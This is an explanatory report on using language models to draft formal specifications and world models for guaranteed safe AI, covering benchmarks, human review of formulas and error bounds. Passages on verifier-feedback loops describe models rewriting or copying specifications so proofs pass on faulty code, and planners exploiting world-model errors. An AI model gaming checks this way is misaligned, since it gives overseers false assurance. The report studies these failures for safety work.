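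One of their examples asks for the first position of a given number in a sorted list. A draft specification that only requires the number to be at the reported position is too weak. For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and the number 20, it accepts any of the three middle positions, though only the first is right.

Each task has an average of 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 incorrect outputs as tests, and a draft has to give the right answer on all of them. Many of the tests come from "hacks", which are inputs that contestants devised to break each other's programs, so they target mistakes people have made. Formulas for a verifier don't normally run like programs, so the team extended Verus to translate them into executable code that gives a definite yes or no in each case.

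If nobody has collected examples of bad behaviour, engineers can create them. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) change one operator in a correct program and keep any output that differs from the right one. A specification that accepts such an output is too weak. For the brake, an engineer might reverse a comparison in the controller or delay braking by one step. Lahiri cautions that the changes should resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems naturally make, and an automatic tool won't necessarily produce those.

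He also describes a formula that GPT-4 wrote for the common elements of two lists. It required that every element of the result occur in both lists and that no element occur twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the empty list satisfies it for any two inputs, just as the parked car satisfies the first two braking rules. Changing "if" to "if and only if" fixed the formula by requiring every shared element to appear in the result. *Spec-Harness* (2026), which tests specifications of Java programs, scores weakness and excessive strength separately for inputs and outputs, so each low score points to a repair of this kind.

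Tests cover only the cases in the suite. *CLEVER* (2025) sets a stricter standard for 161 short programming problems. The language model writes a specification in Lean, a proof assistant, without seeing a human expert's reference specification. A person or another run of the model must then prove the two equivalent. If the proof succeeds, the model's specification agrees with the expert's in every possible case. *VERINA* (2025) first attempts proofs against a reference and then uses tests.

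An equivalence proof shows that a specification is correct only if the reference is correct. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three AI agents on *CLEVER* and found errors in 80 of the 161 human-written references. The benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. In 21 problems, the reference was based on a misreading of the description. The most common error in translating the logic into Lean, found in 15 problems, was writing "P and Q" where "if P then Q" was needed. In the braking rule, that error would give □ (pedestrian ∧ brake), which requires a pedestrian to be ahead at all times.

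No car can satisfy that rule on a road that is sometimes empty, and this exposes a second weakness. *CLEVER* requires a proof of

∀f. (∀x. P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. Q(f, x)).

Under this definition, specifications P and Q are equivalent if every program that meets one on all inputs also meets the other on all inputs. If no program can meet either specification, this condition holds trivially, even if P is about pedestrians and Q is about sorting. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the three models, proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring an example program that satisfies each.

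They also recommend having an AI system build a program from the draft alone. This test revealed empty, contradictory and overly permissive specifications that the equivalence check had missed. An engineer could do the same with a braking rule by asking for the simplest controller that satisfies it. For either of the first two drafts, that controller would keep the brake on.

### What the scores measure

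The results below come from short functions and contest problems, which are far simpler than traffic.

| Study | A draft counts as good if | Best model's result |
|---|---|---|
| *CLEVER*, original evaluation | a proof shows it equivalent to the reference | 2% of 161 |
| Yang and colleagues | a proof shows that it accepts every correct output, and no proof shows that it accepts an incorrect one | 28% of 164 |
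| Agarwal and colleagues | it gives the right answer on every test | 78% of 581 |
| Sosso and colleagues, *CLEVER* problems, minimal prompt | a proof shows it equivalent to the reference | 37% of 161 |
| Sosso and colleagues, same drafts | it is a defensible reading of the problem | 91% of 161 |
| Wang and colleagues, basic prompt | it exposes a faulty program and agrees with the tests | 26% of 903 |

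The 2% figure is out of date, since it comes from 2025 models given ten minutes per problem. The other figures are from late 2025 and 2026, and they differ mainly because the researchers scored the drafts differently. The clearest example is the two rows for Sosso and colleagues, where one set of drafts, written by Claude Opus 4.6 with a minimal prompt, scored 37% under one criterion and 91% under the other. Of the 102 drafts without an equivalence proof, the agent attributed 66 to an error in the reference and 22 to two different but reasonable readings.

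The 91% is probably slightly too high because the agents judged the drafts themselves, although the researchers inspected Claude's reasoning and found it reliable. The 28% is almost certainly too low. Yang and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which had the best score, to prove that each specification accepts its problem's correct outputs, about 750 per problem. The model managed this for only 50 of the 164 specifications experts had written by hand, and for 46 of its own drafts. Its score therefore reflects the limits of its proofs at least as much as the quality of its drafts.

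Wang and colleagues turned off extended reasoning in every model they tested, including GPT-5.5, which reached 26%. Their automatic check couldn't classify 303 of GPT-5.5's 727 well-formed drafts, often because the formulas were too complex. People who reviewed a sample of 50 judged 15 faithful, while the automatic check had counted 7.

The tests of Agarwal and colleagues are the most informative of these because they need neither a reference nor a proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model of early 2026, wrote a formula with no detectable fault for about three problems in four. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 58% and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 51%, each with a budget of $2.50 per problem. Newer models may well do better, but a finite set of tests will miss some faults.

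For safety, it matters whether a wrong formula rejects good cases or accepts bad ones. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote formulas that accepted all the valid inputs and correct outputs for 77% of the problems. When the tests also included invalid inputs and incorrect outputs, which the formulas had to reject, the figure fell to 58%. About one in four of the formulas that accepted every good case therefore also accepted at least one bad one. The agents had received three sample tests for each problem, all of them good cases, much as they would from an engineer who illustrated a braking rule only with examples of cars that behave well.

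Writing a specification also seems to be a separate skill from solving the problem. On 187 problems with a single correct output, GPT-5.3-Codex got the specification wrong but had also tried to write an ordinary program, and it succeeded with the program on 153 of them. When asked to judge its own faulty specifications, the same model approved 49 out of 191, or 26%. Having a language model review its own drafts is therefore useful, but it leaves many errors for someone else to find.

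Asking for several drafts can also reveal hidden defaults. Sosso and colleagues told Claude to write all the defensible readings, up to four, of each of the 105 problems where a more detailed prompt had not led to an equivalence proof. The reference was sound for 24 of these problems, and one of the readings matched it in 9 of the 24. The most common differences concerned inputs at the edge of what the problem allows, like the pedestrian who steps out 4 metres ahead. Listing readings therefore helps, but the list may not include the intended one.

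It can be more efficient to find a case where two drafts disagree and ask the engineer about it. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that does this for ordinary code. If a user requests code that finds the elements two lists share, TiCoder prompts the user to say whether the answer for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should be [2, 2]. For the third and fourth braking rules, the question would be about the pedestrian who walks past the bumper of a stationary car. The engineer can answer without reading either formula.

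### Drafts that follow the program

Most of these studies gave the language model a description of the problem, and sometimes a correct program. In practice, the program may be wrong, which is why it needs verifying. Wang and colleagues therefore collected 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs submitted to programming contests. They gave each one to a language model with the problem statement and asked for a specification. A faithful specification should let the correct programs pass and make the incorrect ones fail.

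GPT-5.5's specifications accepted 126 of the correct programs (25%) and 33 of the incorrect ones (3.7%). If half of the programs reaching the verifier were faulty, about 13% of those that passed would be faulty at these rates. That is an improvement on 50%, but someone who reads "formally verified" will expect a much lower rate.

Of the 33 specifications that let a faulty program through, 6 were too weak. The other 27 described what the program did instead of what the problem required. The two smaller models produced more of both kinds.

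For correct programs, a specification copied from the code can be easier to verify than one written from the problem. GPT-5.5's success rate was 25% when it was given both the problem and the program, but 37% when it was given only the program. One problem defines a rhombus of order n by starting from a single cell and repeatedly adding all the neighbouring cells, and asks for the number of cells. Given this definition, the model wrote a specification that added the cells step by step, and the verifier couldn't prove that the program's formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1, gives the same total. Given only the program, it copied the formula into the specification, and the proof succeeded at once. The copied specification is worthless as a check, because the proof would succeed even if the formula were wrong.

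Many tools send the verifier's error messages back to the language model, which revises its draft specification until the proof succeeds. If the program is wrong, this rewards the model for changing the specification to match the mistake. Wang and colleagues tried a more careful procedure. The model first works out the requirement without seeing the code, and a second language model can then stop the revisions while the proof is still failing. Across the three models, the share of faulty programs that received a faithful specification rose from 25% to 29%. GPT-5.4-mini gained the most and reached 32%, the best result in the study. But GPT-5.5's count of faithful specifications fell from 256 before the revisions to 251 after.

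An engineer can remove most of this temptation by withholding the controller's code until the braking rule is final. This makes the proof harder, because the verifier often needs intermediate statements about the code. A language model that isn't allowed to change the rule can write those statements later.

Even a weak specification can catch some errors. Lahiri reports that conditions written by language models detected one in eight real bugs in a collection of large Java projects, including some that an established tool missed. That is a good result for finding bugs, but a safety guarantee also has to rule out faults that no one has found.

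### World models as programs

A language model can write a world model in the same way. Asked for a model of the emergency brake, it might produce this:

```
start with d = 60, v = 20, brake off
repeat every half second:
    if the brake is off, switch it on with probability 0.9
    d := d − v/2
    if the brake is on, v := max(v − 4, 0)
```

The program is correct for the dry road in the earlier example. Some of its defaults are easy to see, such as the value of 4 for the speed lost every half second. A reviewer who thinks of rain can replace it with 2.5.

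Other defaults have no number to replace. In this program the pedestrian stands still because only the car's speed changes d, and to discover this a reviewer has to notice that a line for the pedestrian's movement is missing. If a child runs towards the car at 3 metres per second, the distance shrinks by another 1.5 metres in each step. A car that first detects the child at the third look then comes within 5 metres while it is still moving. Only the first two looks are early enough, so the probability of keeping the rule falls from 0.999 to 0.99 and failures become ten times as common.

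The choice of variables imposes a more basic limit. Because d is the program's only measure of position, the program can't represent a pedestrian standing on the pavement, and no formula about the model can refer to her.

Engineers can run such a program and compare its predictions with recordings, which they can't do with a formula alone. But the predictions will perfectly match recordings of pedestrians who stand still, so the comparison reveals the missing line only if the recordings include a pedestrian who moves.

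Few studies have measured how well language models write specifications and model code. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) comes closest. It tested 25 open-weight models on describing 26 systems in TLA+, a language for describing how a system moves from state to state in a form that a model checker can explore. With the best of four kinds of prompt, 56 of 650 descriptions (8.6%) passed the model checker. None passed with the other three kinds.

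These numbers should not count for much. The study attributes the zeros to technical failures such as missing modules, which are unrelated to a description's accuracy. The language models tested were also well behind the best available. Even when a description passes, the model checker can confirm only that it has the properties listed for it, not that it describes the intended system.

3DGen, a system that Lahiri describes, is a more encouraging case. Several AI agents turn the written standards of internet protocols into formal descriptions of message formats, and the system generates test messages to help them correct their drafts. A verified compiler then turns each description into a program that reads such messages. The system has done this for 20 standard formats. It had the advantage of working from a committee's detailed account of what a valid message looks like, and no such document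 exists for pedestrians.

### Proofs of an unintended statement

Sosso and colleagues had agents write programs and prove them correct against the *CLEVER* reference specifications, some of which were flawed. Claude Opus 4.6 proved a program correct against 34 of the flawed references, and GPT-5.4 did so against 33. Lean correctly accepted these proofs because each program satisfied the specification as written. Attempting the proofs exposed only about half of the flawed references. The agents found the rest by comparing the specifications with the English descriptions.

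Mathematicians have the same problem when they state open questions in Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of such statements, calls an unfaithful statement a misformalisation and distinguishes three causes. The translation may be wrong although the original is clear, the original may leave out a detail, or the original may not say what its author meant. In the brake example, the first would be a > in place of a ≥, the second a request that doesn't mention stationary cars, and the third an engineer who asked for the wrong thing. The third is the hardest for a Lean expert to repair, because the repair takes knowledge of the subject.

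Problem 978 of the mathematician Paul Erdős took several attempts to formalize. It asks whether infinitely many values f(n) of a polynomial f of degree k are free of (k − 2)th powers, meaning that no prime p has p^(k−2) as a divisor of the value. If one such power divides every value of f, the answer is trivially no. A mathematician would exclude that case without mentioning it, but the formal version has to exclude it explicitly. The contributors eventually added this condition and two others to the original question. The project also occasionally runs AI systems on its statements, which either solves a problem or shows that its statement needs revision.

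The most prominent recent case is OpenAI's computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. A committee of five outside experts reviewed the proof and reported its conclusions in Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. They write that for a problem like this, a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard question is whether the theorem is the one announced. In a statement three weeks earlier, Douglas and colleagues said they were checking that the definitions and problem statements in Lean matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

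The check showed that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that OpenAI had constructed Yang–Mills theory. The committee formulated stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them, so the announced result stands. Lean could not have detected this problem, because the proof of the weaker theorem was correct.

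## What human reviewers can check

The committee that examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof could tell that the formal theorem was too weak because its members knew what physicists mean by the theory. The guaranteed safe AI framework relies on people, including some outside the company that built the system, to make similar judgments about ordinary systems. For the emergency brake, these reviewers would have three jobs. They would have to read the formula and work out which cars it allows. They would also have to find out what the detector treats as a pedestrian, which nobody can do by reading it. Finally, they would have to judge whether a car with this formula and this detector does what people want.

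Nearly all the experiments so far concern formulas, and the results are discouraging.

### Reading a formula

Two researchers at a talk on robot planning noticed a mistake in the introduction to linear temporal logic that the speaker and, apparently, the rest of the audience had missed. The incident led Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues to test how well people understand short formulas about things like a panel of coloured lights (*Little Tricky Logic*, 2022). Participants translated between formulas and English in both directions. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later ran similar tests on other groups (*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*).

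| Participants | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 11 students on a later run of the course | 24% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who knew the logic | 15% | 28% |
| 24 people reached through a symposium on temporal logic | 20% | 34% |
| 31 students who had only a textbook | 48% | 66% |

The groups answered different questions, so small differences between the rows mean little. The symposium group also had to handle a variant of the logic for finite sequences.

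In the earlier study, the most common mistake in writing rules was leaving out "always". If an engineer writes pedestrian → brake without the "always" operator (□) in front, the rule applies only to the first moment of the drive, and any car that sets off on an empty road satisfies it. People may forget the operator because the request "the car must brake for pedestrians" doesn't contain the word "always".

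Many participants misread "until". The formula brake U clear requires the car to brake until the road is clear, and it also requires the road to become clear eventually. About half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 overlooked the second requirement. A reader who makes this mistake will think a car follows the rule if it waits for a crowd that never disperses, but that car breaks the rule.

People are clearly better at reading formulas than at writing them, and a language model can take over the writing. But researchers who knew the logic still misread about one in six of these formulas, even though each had only a few symbols.

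### Judging what a formula allows

Even with a correct translation, a reviewer auditing a rule has to think through the behaviours it permits and notice any that nobody would want. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* with a game of capture the flag on a grid. STL stands for signal temporal logic, which adds numerical quantities and time windows to the operators used so far. The paper's title also expands it as "surprisingly tricky logic".

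Each of the 62 participants received a map and a specification, which is a set of constraints on how the blue player may move. Blue wins by fetching a flag and bringing it home while avoiding the red players, who stand still. Participants had to say whether the specification was valid (every route that satisfies the constraints wins), whether some permitted route loses, or whether no route satisfies the constraints. They judged 30 cases each and got 45% right on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

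More often than not, participants judged a specification valid, even when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it.

The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, though the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of 0.28). They were also very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong. The format of the cases (raw formulas, indented English or decision trees) made no detectable difference to scores, although participants preferred the English. Unfamiliar symbols are therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle.

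In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people check specifications by making them work through examples. In a similar game with only two possible answers, some of the 55 participants had to draw three winning routes that the specification permitted before calling it valid, or one permitted losing route before calling it invalid.

| Condition | Accuracy | Average time |
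|---|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Examples required | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Examples required, and a program checks them | 67% | 40 minutes |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance. When no program checked the examples, 34% of the routes people drew broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. People who wrongly approved a bad specification were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They had found their three good routes, but the specification also allowed a bad one.

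One participant had a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to lose. For a braking rule, that would mean looking for the worst car that still passes, such as one that never leaves the garage.

The researchers used winning as a stand-in for the kind of intention that people have trouble writing down, though it is fair to object that winning has an exact definition and a model checker could have solved these puzzles in moments. If an engineer could state everything she wanted from the brake, the verifier could check it and reviewers would have nothing left to audit.

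The study's setting is a more serious limitation. Most participants were new to the logic, all were new to the task, and they spent only minutes on it for modest pay. An engineer with ten years' experience of brakes and a month for the review would surely do better, though nobody has measured how much. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures directly to real-world validation. They note that, of 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal-logic specifications were interpretable, none had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors.

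### Reviewing a draft from a language model

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) studies a task closer to how engineers now work. All 86 participants could read Python, and two thirds were professional developers. Each judged ten assertions (short checks on a function's output) written by language models. They could see the function and its description, and were told to assume that the function was correct.

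Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were equally confident about both. One faulty assertion was for a function that returns the elements two lists share, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function should return [1], but the assertion gave [1, 1] as the answer. Only 10% of the people who saw that assertion identified it as wrong, while 92% approved the correct one. Experience with programming, Python or assertions did not predict who did well.

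Suppose a fifth of the drafts that reach a reviewer are wrong, and she performs like these participants. Of all the drafts, 0.8 × 0.74 = 59% are correct and approved, and 0.2 × 0.51 = 10% are wrong and approved. About 15% of the drafts she approves are therefore wrong, down from 20% before her review, and she has rejected a quarter of the good drafts. A second reviewer whose mistakes were independent of hers would lower the error rate to 11%. But nine people in ten missed the error about the shared elements, so two reviewers would probably both miss it.

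In this experiment, an "incorrect" assertion was one that was too strong, meaning it rejected some correct output. Rules that are too weak are the greater danger for a safety guarantee. The evidence on those comes from participants' ratings of how completely each assertion captured the function. For correct assertions, the ratings had a correlation of 0.18 with the assertions' ability to catch artificial bugs. Kaufman and Murali take this as a sign that developers have an intuitive sense of completeness, but the low correlation suggests that any such sense is weak.

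Every assertion came from a language model, so the experiment can't separate deference to AI from the ordinary difficulty of spotting a logical mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It notes that the strength of this bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

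*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed experiments on AI explanations and counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the other studies of that kind found much less bias. This is some reason to expect less automation bias from a certification engineer who has to sign the result than from a lay volunteer.

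Favourable studies of AI-drafted specifications often don't measure whether people can find mistakes by reading. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 participants rated an AI tool's specifications about as highly as the reference ones. People were also confident about the wrong assertions, so a good rating is weak evidence that they would have caught a mistake. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), seven master's students completed 86% of their verification tasks with an AI tool. But their exercises included tests that only a correct specification would pass, so the students didn't have to find wrong drafts by reading.

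### Aids for reviewers

Software can help by showing reviewers behaviours instead of formulas. STL Debugger, for example, generates behaviours that fit a formula, so that the formula's author can notice any she didn't intend. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes using it to write formulas for dangerous traffic situations and reports, from first-hand experience rather than an experiment, that it was useful even to people who already had a background in logic.

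What reviewers can notice depends on which behaviours the software selects. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people behaviours that only just satisfy the formula, which is possible because signal temporal logic assigns each behaviour a margin. For □ (d > 5), the margin is the car's smallest distance from the pedestrian, minus 5 metres. A car that stops 5.1 metres away has a margin of 0.1 metres and would come up early in the search. But a car that never moves and stays 60 metres away has a margin of 55 metres, so the search would leave it out, even though it shows what is wrong with the rule.

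The best measured result comes from asking people about cases where two candidates differ, as TiCoder does for ordinary code. According to Lahiri, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without the tool and 84% with it, and found the work less demanding. The original study, *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), lists specifications such as preconditions and postconditions as a possible next step.

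Siu and colleagues recommend having people choose among several specifications instead of approving a single one, because they then have no default to accept. This is consistent with the capture-the-flag results. But with this method, people are only asked about points where the specifications differ. If every draft of a braking rule omits cyclists, reviewers won't be asked about them.

Translation back into plain language is probably the most popular aid for reviewers. In *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026), one language model translates the formal text into English without seeing the original requirement, and another judges whether the translation and the requirement have the same meaning. If the first model were given a requirement that the car brake for pedestrians, it might add that to its translation of a formula that doesn't require it.

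It is less clear that a translation helps a human reader. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, some assertions came with a plain-language comment, and even exact comments did not improve accuracy. Incomplete comments may well have lowered it. Participants who saw one were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for those who saw no comment, and they felt more confident. The drop in accuracy is statistically clear only relative to exact comments. For the braking rule with clauses about distance and progress, an incomplete comment might be "the car always stays more than 5 metres away from people", which leaves out the clause about progress.

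Automatic judges have done better on mathematical statements. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) uses a test that accepts a translation into Lean if Lean can process it and two language models from different families agree that it is faithful. The test matched the majority of human reviewers in 91.5% of cases. It rarely accepted a bad translation, but it rejected some good ones. For two of the models tested, only 4 of 54 rejections were real translation errors. As drafts improve, a larger share of rejections are false alarms, and reviewers who have checked many of these may check later rejections less carefully.

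Provenance records let reviewers trace an approval, but they don't make it right. *EconCSLib* (2026), a library of economic theory in Lean, shows reviewers each statement from a paper next to its formal version and a translation of that version back into ordinary language, made without seeing the original. It then stores who approved the match and when, together with a hash of the formal statement. A hash is a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone edits it, so an old approval can't carry over unnoticed to a new statement. With such a record, an auditor of the brake could find out whether a person or a language model chose the 5 metres, and ask why. *EconCSLib* reports that most of the errors found so far arose when matching statements to their formal versions.

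### ARIA's programme and the question of what people want

ARIA, the British research agency, is funding work on several of these aids. Its *Safeguarded AI* programme originally set aside £18 million of its £59 million budget for AI systems specialised in formal modelling and proof. In November 2025, ARIA dropped that part and put the money into its toolkit for writing, checking and auditing formal models. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway.

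If AI systems can produce proofs easily, human effort shifts to checking the specifications and assumptions behind them. Nora Ammann writes in the May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that as proof scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She wants tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and that let people inspect where a particular choice came from. The experiments on reading formulas suggest that this is the right priority but will be difficult. The thesis does not yet have results on how well people audit with such tools.

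Ammann also wants elicitation tools, which help people put into words what they know but have never written down. A driving instructor knows that a ball rolling into the road often has a child running after it. She might not think to mention this if an engineer asked her for a braking rule, but she would answer at once if a program displayed a ball and the question "Should the car slow down?" Her answer could then become a clause that other people can read and dispute. But the program's scenarios would have to include the ball, and nobody can be sure that they will cover everything.

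Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right, because the intention exists only in the user's head. That works for someone who wants a program to compare two lists, but a braking system affects passengers, pedestrians and the driver behind, who may want different things. A larger safety distance protects a person on the crossing but makes sudden stops more frequent for everyone else. Ammann's thesis treats this as an open problem that needs social science as well as software, and proposes that groups of affected people deliberate about acceptable risks. The experiments on reading formulas don't show whether such deliberation would produce a fair result, because their participants were told what counted as winning.

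The thesis also raises a practical difficulty for outside reviewers, who need good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in front of them. If the company retrains its detector after the audit, the formula and the certificate may look exactly the same.

### Checking a neural network

A reviewer can test a detector on photographs even though she can't read it. Being testable this way makes it easier to audit than a formula in one respect. A city official who has never heard of temporal logic can recognize a woman in a wheelchair as a pedestrian and check whether the network labels her as one. The official can also bring her own photographs, so she doesn't have to rely on the company's choice of streets and weather.

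Pairs of pictures that differ in only one respect are especially useful. If the detector finds a man in a light coat and misses him in a dark one, the reviewer learns of a specific failure that an average detection rate would hide. Mootz and colleagues used the same idea with the block in their maze.

Tests show how the network responds to the test pictures, and with enough independent samples, reviewers can estimate an upper limit on how often it fails under similar conditions. Tests can't reveal the rule the network follows. A detector that recognises every wheelchair user in the official's photographs may be responding to the wheels. It could then make the vehicle brake for shopping trolleys, or miss someone whose wheels are behind a parked car. The official would find out only if she thought to test those cases.

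A reviewer can use documentation of the training data to decide what to check. If the records list forty thousand images of adults in daylight and none of wheelchair users at night, she knows what to photograph next. In the labelling instructions, she can find decisions that no test of reasonable size would uncover, such as counting scooter riders as vehicles. But she can't learn from these documents what the network learned from the data. In the example of the pedestrian and the red light, 27 interpretations fitted the labels, and even a full description of the data would not have shown which one the network had learned.

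Researchers can sometimes distinguish such cases by inspecting the network's internals. They often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact about the scene from the activity of the network's neurons. If a probe can recover the colour of the coat, the information is there, but the network may not use it. Researchers can test this by altering that activity and checking whether the output changes. If the probes they try can't recover the block's position from a world model, that strongly suggests the model has lost it, though a better probe might still succeed.

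A neural network's internal activity can be useful even when nobody understands it. The guard on the taxiing aircraft, for example, relies on certain neurons to reject images. A reviewer doesn't need to know what those neurons represent to measure how often the guard rejects the right images.

However, somebody has to look at the images that activate a group of neurons and decide that they show pedestrians before saying that the group represents "pedestrian". They face the same doubts about a figure on a poster or a child on a scooter as the people who labelled the training data.

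## How errors in learned parts combine, and ways to bound them

A certificate for the emergency brake should give one figure for the whole system, which a short calculation can produce from three separate results. The verifier bounds violations in the model, tests give an error rate for the detector, and recordings give an error rate for the model of how the pedestrian moves.

### Adding up the errors

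Imagine that the real car and the car in the model start from the same state and run side by side. Let V be the event that the real car breaks the rule at some point during the approach. Three other events matter:

- M: the car in the model breaks the rule.
- T: at some step, the world changes in a way that the model got wrong.
- G: at some step, a predicate has the wrong truth value, for example because the detector misses a pedestrian.

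If neither T nor G happens, the two runs are identical and every predicate is right, so the real car breaks the rule only if the model's car does. Every real violation therefore involves at least one of the three events, and

P(V) ≤ P(M) + P(T) + P(G).

The sum counts an approach twice if two things go wrong in it, so it can be too high but never too low, however strongly the errors are linked. Mathematicians call this a union bound. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses the same step in a proof about AI agents that accept human correction, adding the probabilities of the different kinds of failure in each round and then adding the totals across rounds.

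Suppose the verifier proves that P(M) is at most one in a million, the detector errs in at most one approach in a thousand, and the model of movement is perfect. The total is 0.000001 + 0.001 = 0.001001, or about one in a thousand. Proving a bound on P(M) a thousand times smaller would lower the total only to 0.001000001, while halving the detector's error rate would nearly halve it. All the figures have to cover the same stretch of driving. If the detector's one in a thousand is a rate per image, and an approach contains 20 images, P(G) could be as high as 2%.

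Redundant sensors can reduce the largest term. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components fail independently, each once in n cases, they fail together only once in n² cases. A camera and a radar that each miss one pedestrian in a thousand would then both miss the same pedestrian once in a million. But if heavy spray blinds both sensors in one in ten thousand approaches, that shared cause alone makes the joint failure rate a hundred times higher than if the failures were independent.

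### Errors in what the specification means

The sum covers only violations of the specification, not cases where the specification itself allows something people would never accept. Engineers can count a detector's errors by comparing its output with labels. They have no such labels for the specification, because if they had the right verdict for every possible drive, they would use those verdicts as the specification.

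An error in the rule is also systematic. If the rule omits cyclists, it omits them on every drive, and the number of people hurt depends on the traffic and on what the car happens to do. Benchmarks don't provide the probability that the rule is wrong either. The best score in the tests by Agarwal and colleagues, 78%, is a frequency among contest problems, so a reviewer can infer very little from it about one braking rule. She could instead state a degree of belief, say 90% that the rule is right, but the remaining 10% would be far larger than everything else in the sum and would be based only on her judgment.

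Some of this problem is hidden inside P(G). If the labelling instructions exclude people on scooters, a detector that ignores a child on a scooter matches the labels, so the measured error rate does not include the miss.

### When a planner searches for the errors

An error rate applies to the mix of situations in the test data. A planner, which compares many possible actions and picks the best, can change how often those situations arise.

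Suppose the detector misses half of all pedestrians when the car drives in the left lane against a low sun, and makes no other mistakes. If one test drive in 500 took place under those conditions, the measured error rate is 1/500 × 1/2, or one in a thousand. Now suppose a planner chooses the lane by predicted travel time, and the car must brake when the detector reports a pedestrian. Because the car rarely brakes in the left lane against a low sun, the planner predicts that lane will be fastest and always chooses it, so the error rate on those drives is one in two.

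If the planner makes every situation at most κ times as frequent as in the tests, an error rate of ε can rise to κε. In the example, κ is 500. If the planner can reach situations that the tests never included, κ has no limit and the measured rate doesn't bound the error rate in use.

The more candidates a planner compares, the more likely it is to find such an error. If the model wrongly rates one plan in a thousand as excellent, and the planner draws 9,000 plans independently, its chance of drawing at least one of them is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰⁰, about 99.99%. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes this as optimisation concentrating on model errors that are rare in the data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) adds that the chosen plans lead into regions with little or no training data, where the errors are large and build up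 from step to step. The paper's remedy is to run the planner's own plans and train the model further on what actually happens.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect on published world models. Their standard planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples again around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. In the Wall task, an agent must go through a door into another room. After every round, the team ran the current plan in the simulator to check whether it worked.

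The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. Within the first 30 rounds, the planner found a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems, but for 64 of those it ended with a plan that failed. In all 61 cases where the researchers could compare the two plans, the failing one had the lower predicted cost. The predicted cost was also no better than chance at distinguishing failing plans from working ones.

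They traced the failures on Wall to the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for every unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned both rates, and its error on held-out data was still normal, so an engineer who checked only that error would have found nothing wrong. The planner exploited the discrepancy by choosing actions that were too large.

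| Remedy on the Wall task | Success after 30 rounds | Solved problems lost again |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 52% |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 52% | 37% |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 10% |
| Train further on corrected positions | 82% | 5% |

The round-trip check is the team's own method. A small network estimates which actions would lead from each predicted state to the next, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match those estimates. The check works without anyone knowing about the faulty positions. More search seems to make it less effective too, since success with the check fell to 65% when the planner ran for 60 rounds.

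These failures are missed goals in a simulator, not accidents. The team tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, and six of them lost at most 8% of the problems they had solved. On Wall, the ordinary planner also reached 88% when it stopped each search after 10 rounds and could make a second plan. But the experiment shows that a model's average error can look normal while a planner that relies on it gets worse. To use the combined bound, engineers therefore have to measure P(T) and P(G) on runs of the finished system, and again whenever they change the planner.

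### Models that allow more than can happen

One way to reduce P(T) is conservative over-approximation, which Dalrymple and colleagues call for "if feasible" in their definition of guaranteed safe AI. The model includes every place the pedestrian could reach instead of predicting where she will go, and the verifier has to prove the rule for all of those places.

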